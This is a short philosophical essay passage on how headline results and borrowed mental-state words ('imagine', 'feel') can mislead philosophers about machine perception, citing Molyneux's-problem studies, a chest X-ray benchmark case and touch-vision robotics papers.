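Philosophers sometimes rely on a headline result without looking at how researchers got it. From the titles alone, a reader would learn that the newly sighted "fail to match seen with felt" (Held and colleagues) and that chicks "can solve Molyneux's problem" (Versace and colleagues). The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different species and objects, and the patients' eyesight was poor. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus quotes a more alarming case from a 2026 Stanford paper, in which a model took first place on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays. A philosopher who knew only the score could have mistaken it for evidence of machine perception.

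Old arguments about neural networks can mislead as much as new headlines. In *Deep Learning*, Buckner complained that philosophers who did write about these networks tended to recycle the debates of the 1980s and 1990s and ignore what had changed since.

Engineers borrow words for mental states without saying what they mean by them. *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* asks whether a model can "imagine where it is touching". The model receives a touch reading and a picture of the scene, and generates an image that shows the sensor in a plausible place. "Imagine" is a convenient name for this impressive ability, but when a person imagines touching a table, there is usually something it is like to do so, and the accuracy of the generated image is no evidence that the same is true of the model. The word "feel" in the title of *Let Robots Feel Your Touch* raises the same problem,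 since the system it describes works out tactile signals from images of people being touched.

The remedy is for engineers to define "feels". If they mean that a robot predicts the readings of a touch sensor, they can measure how well it does this, and nobody needs to object. If they mean more than that, they need to argue that the robot has whatever else the word implies.
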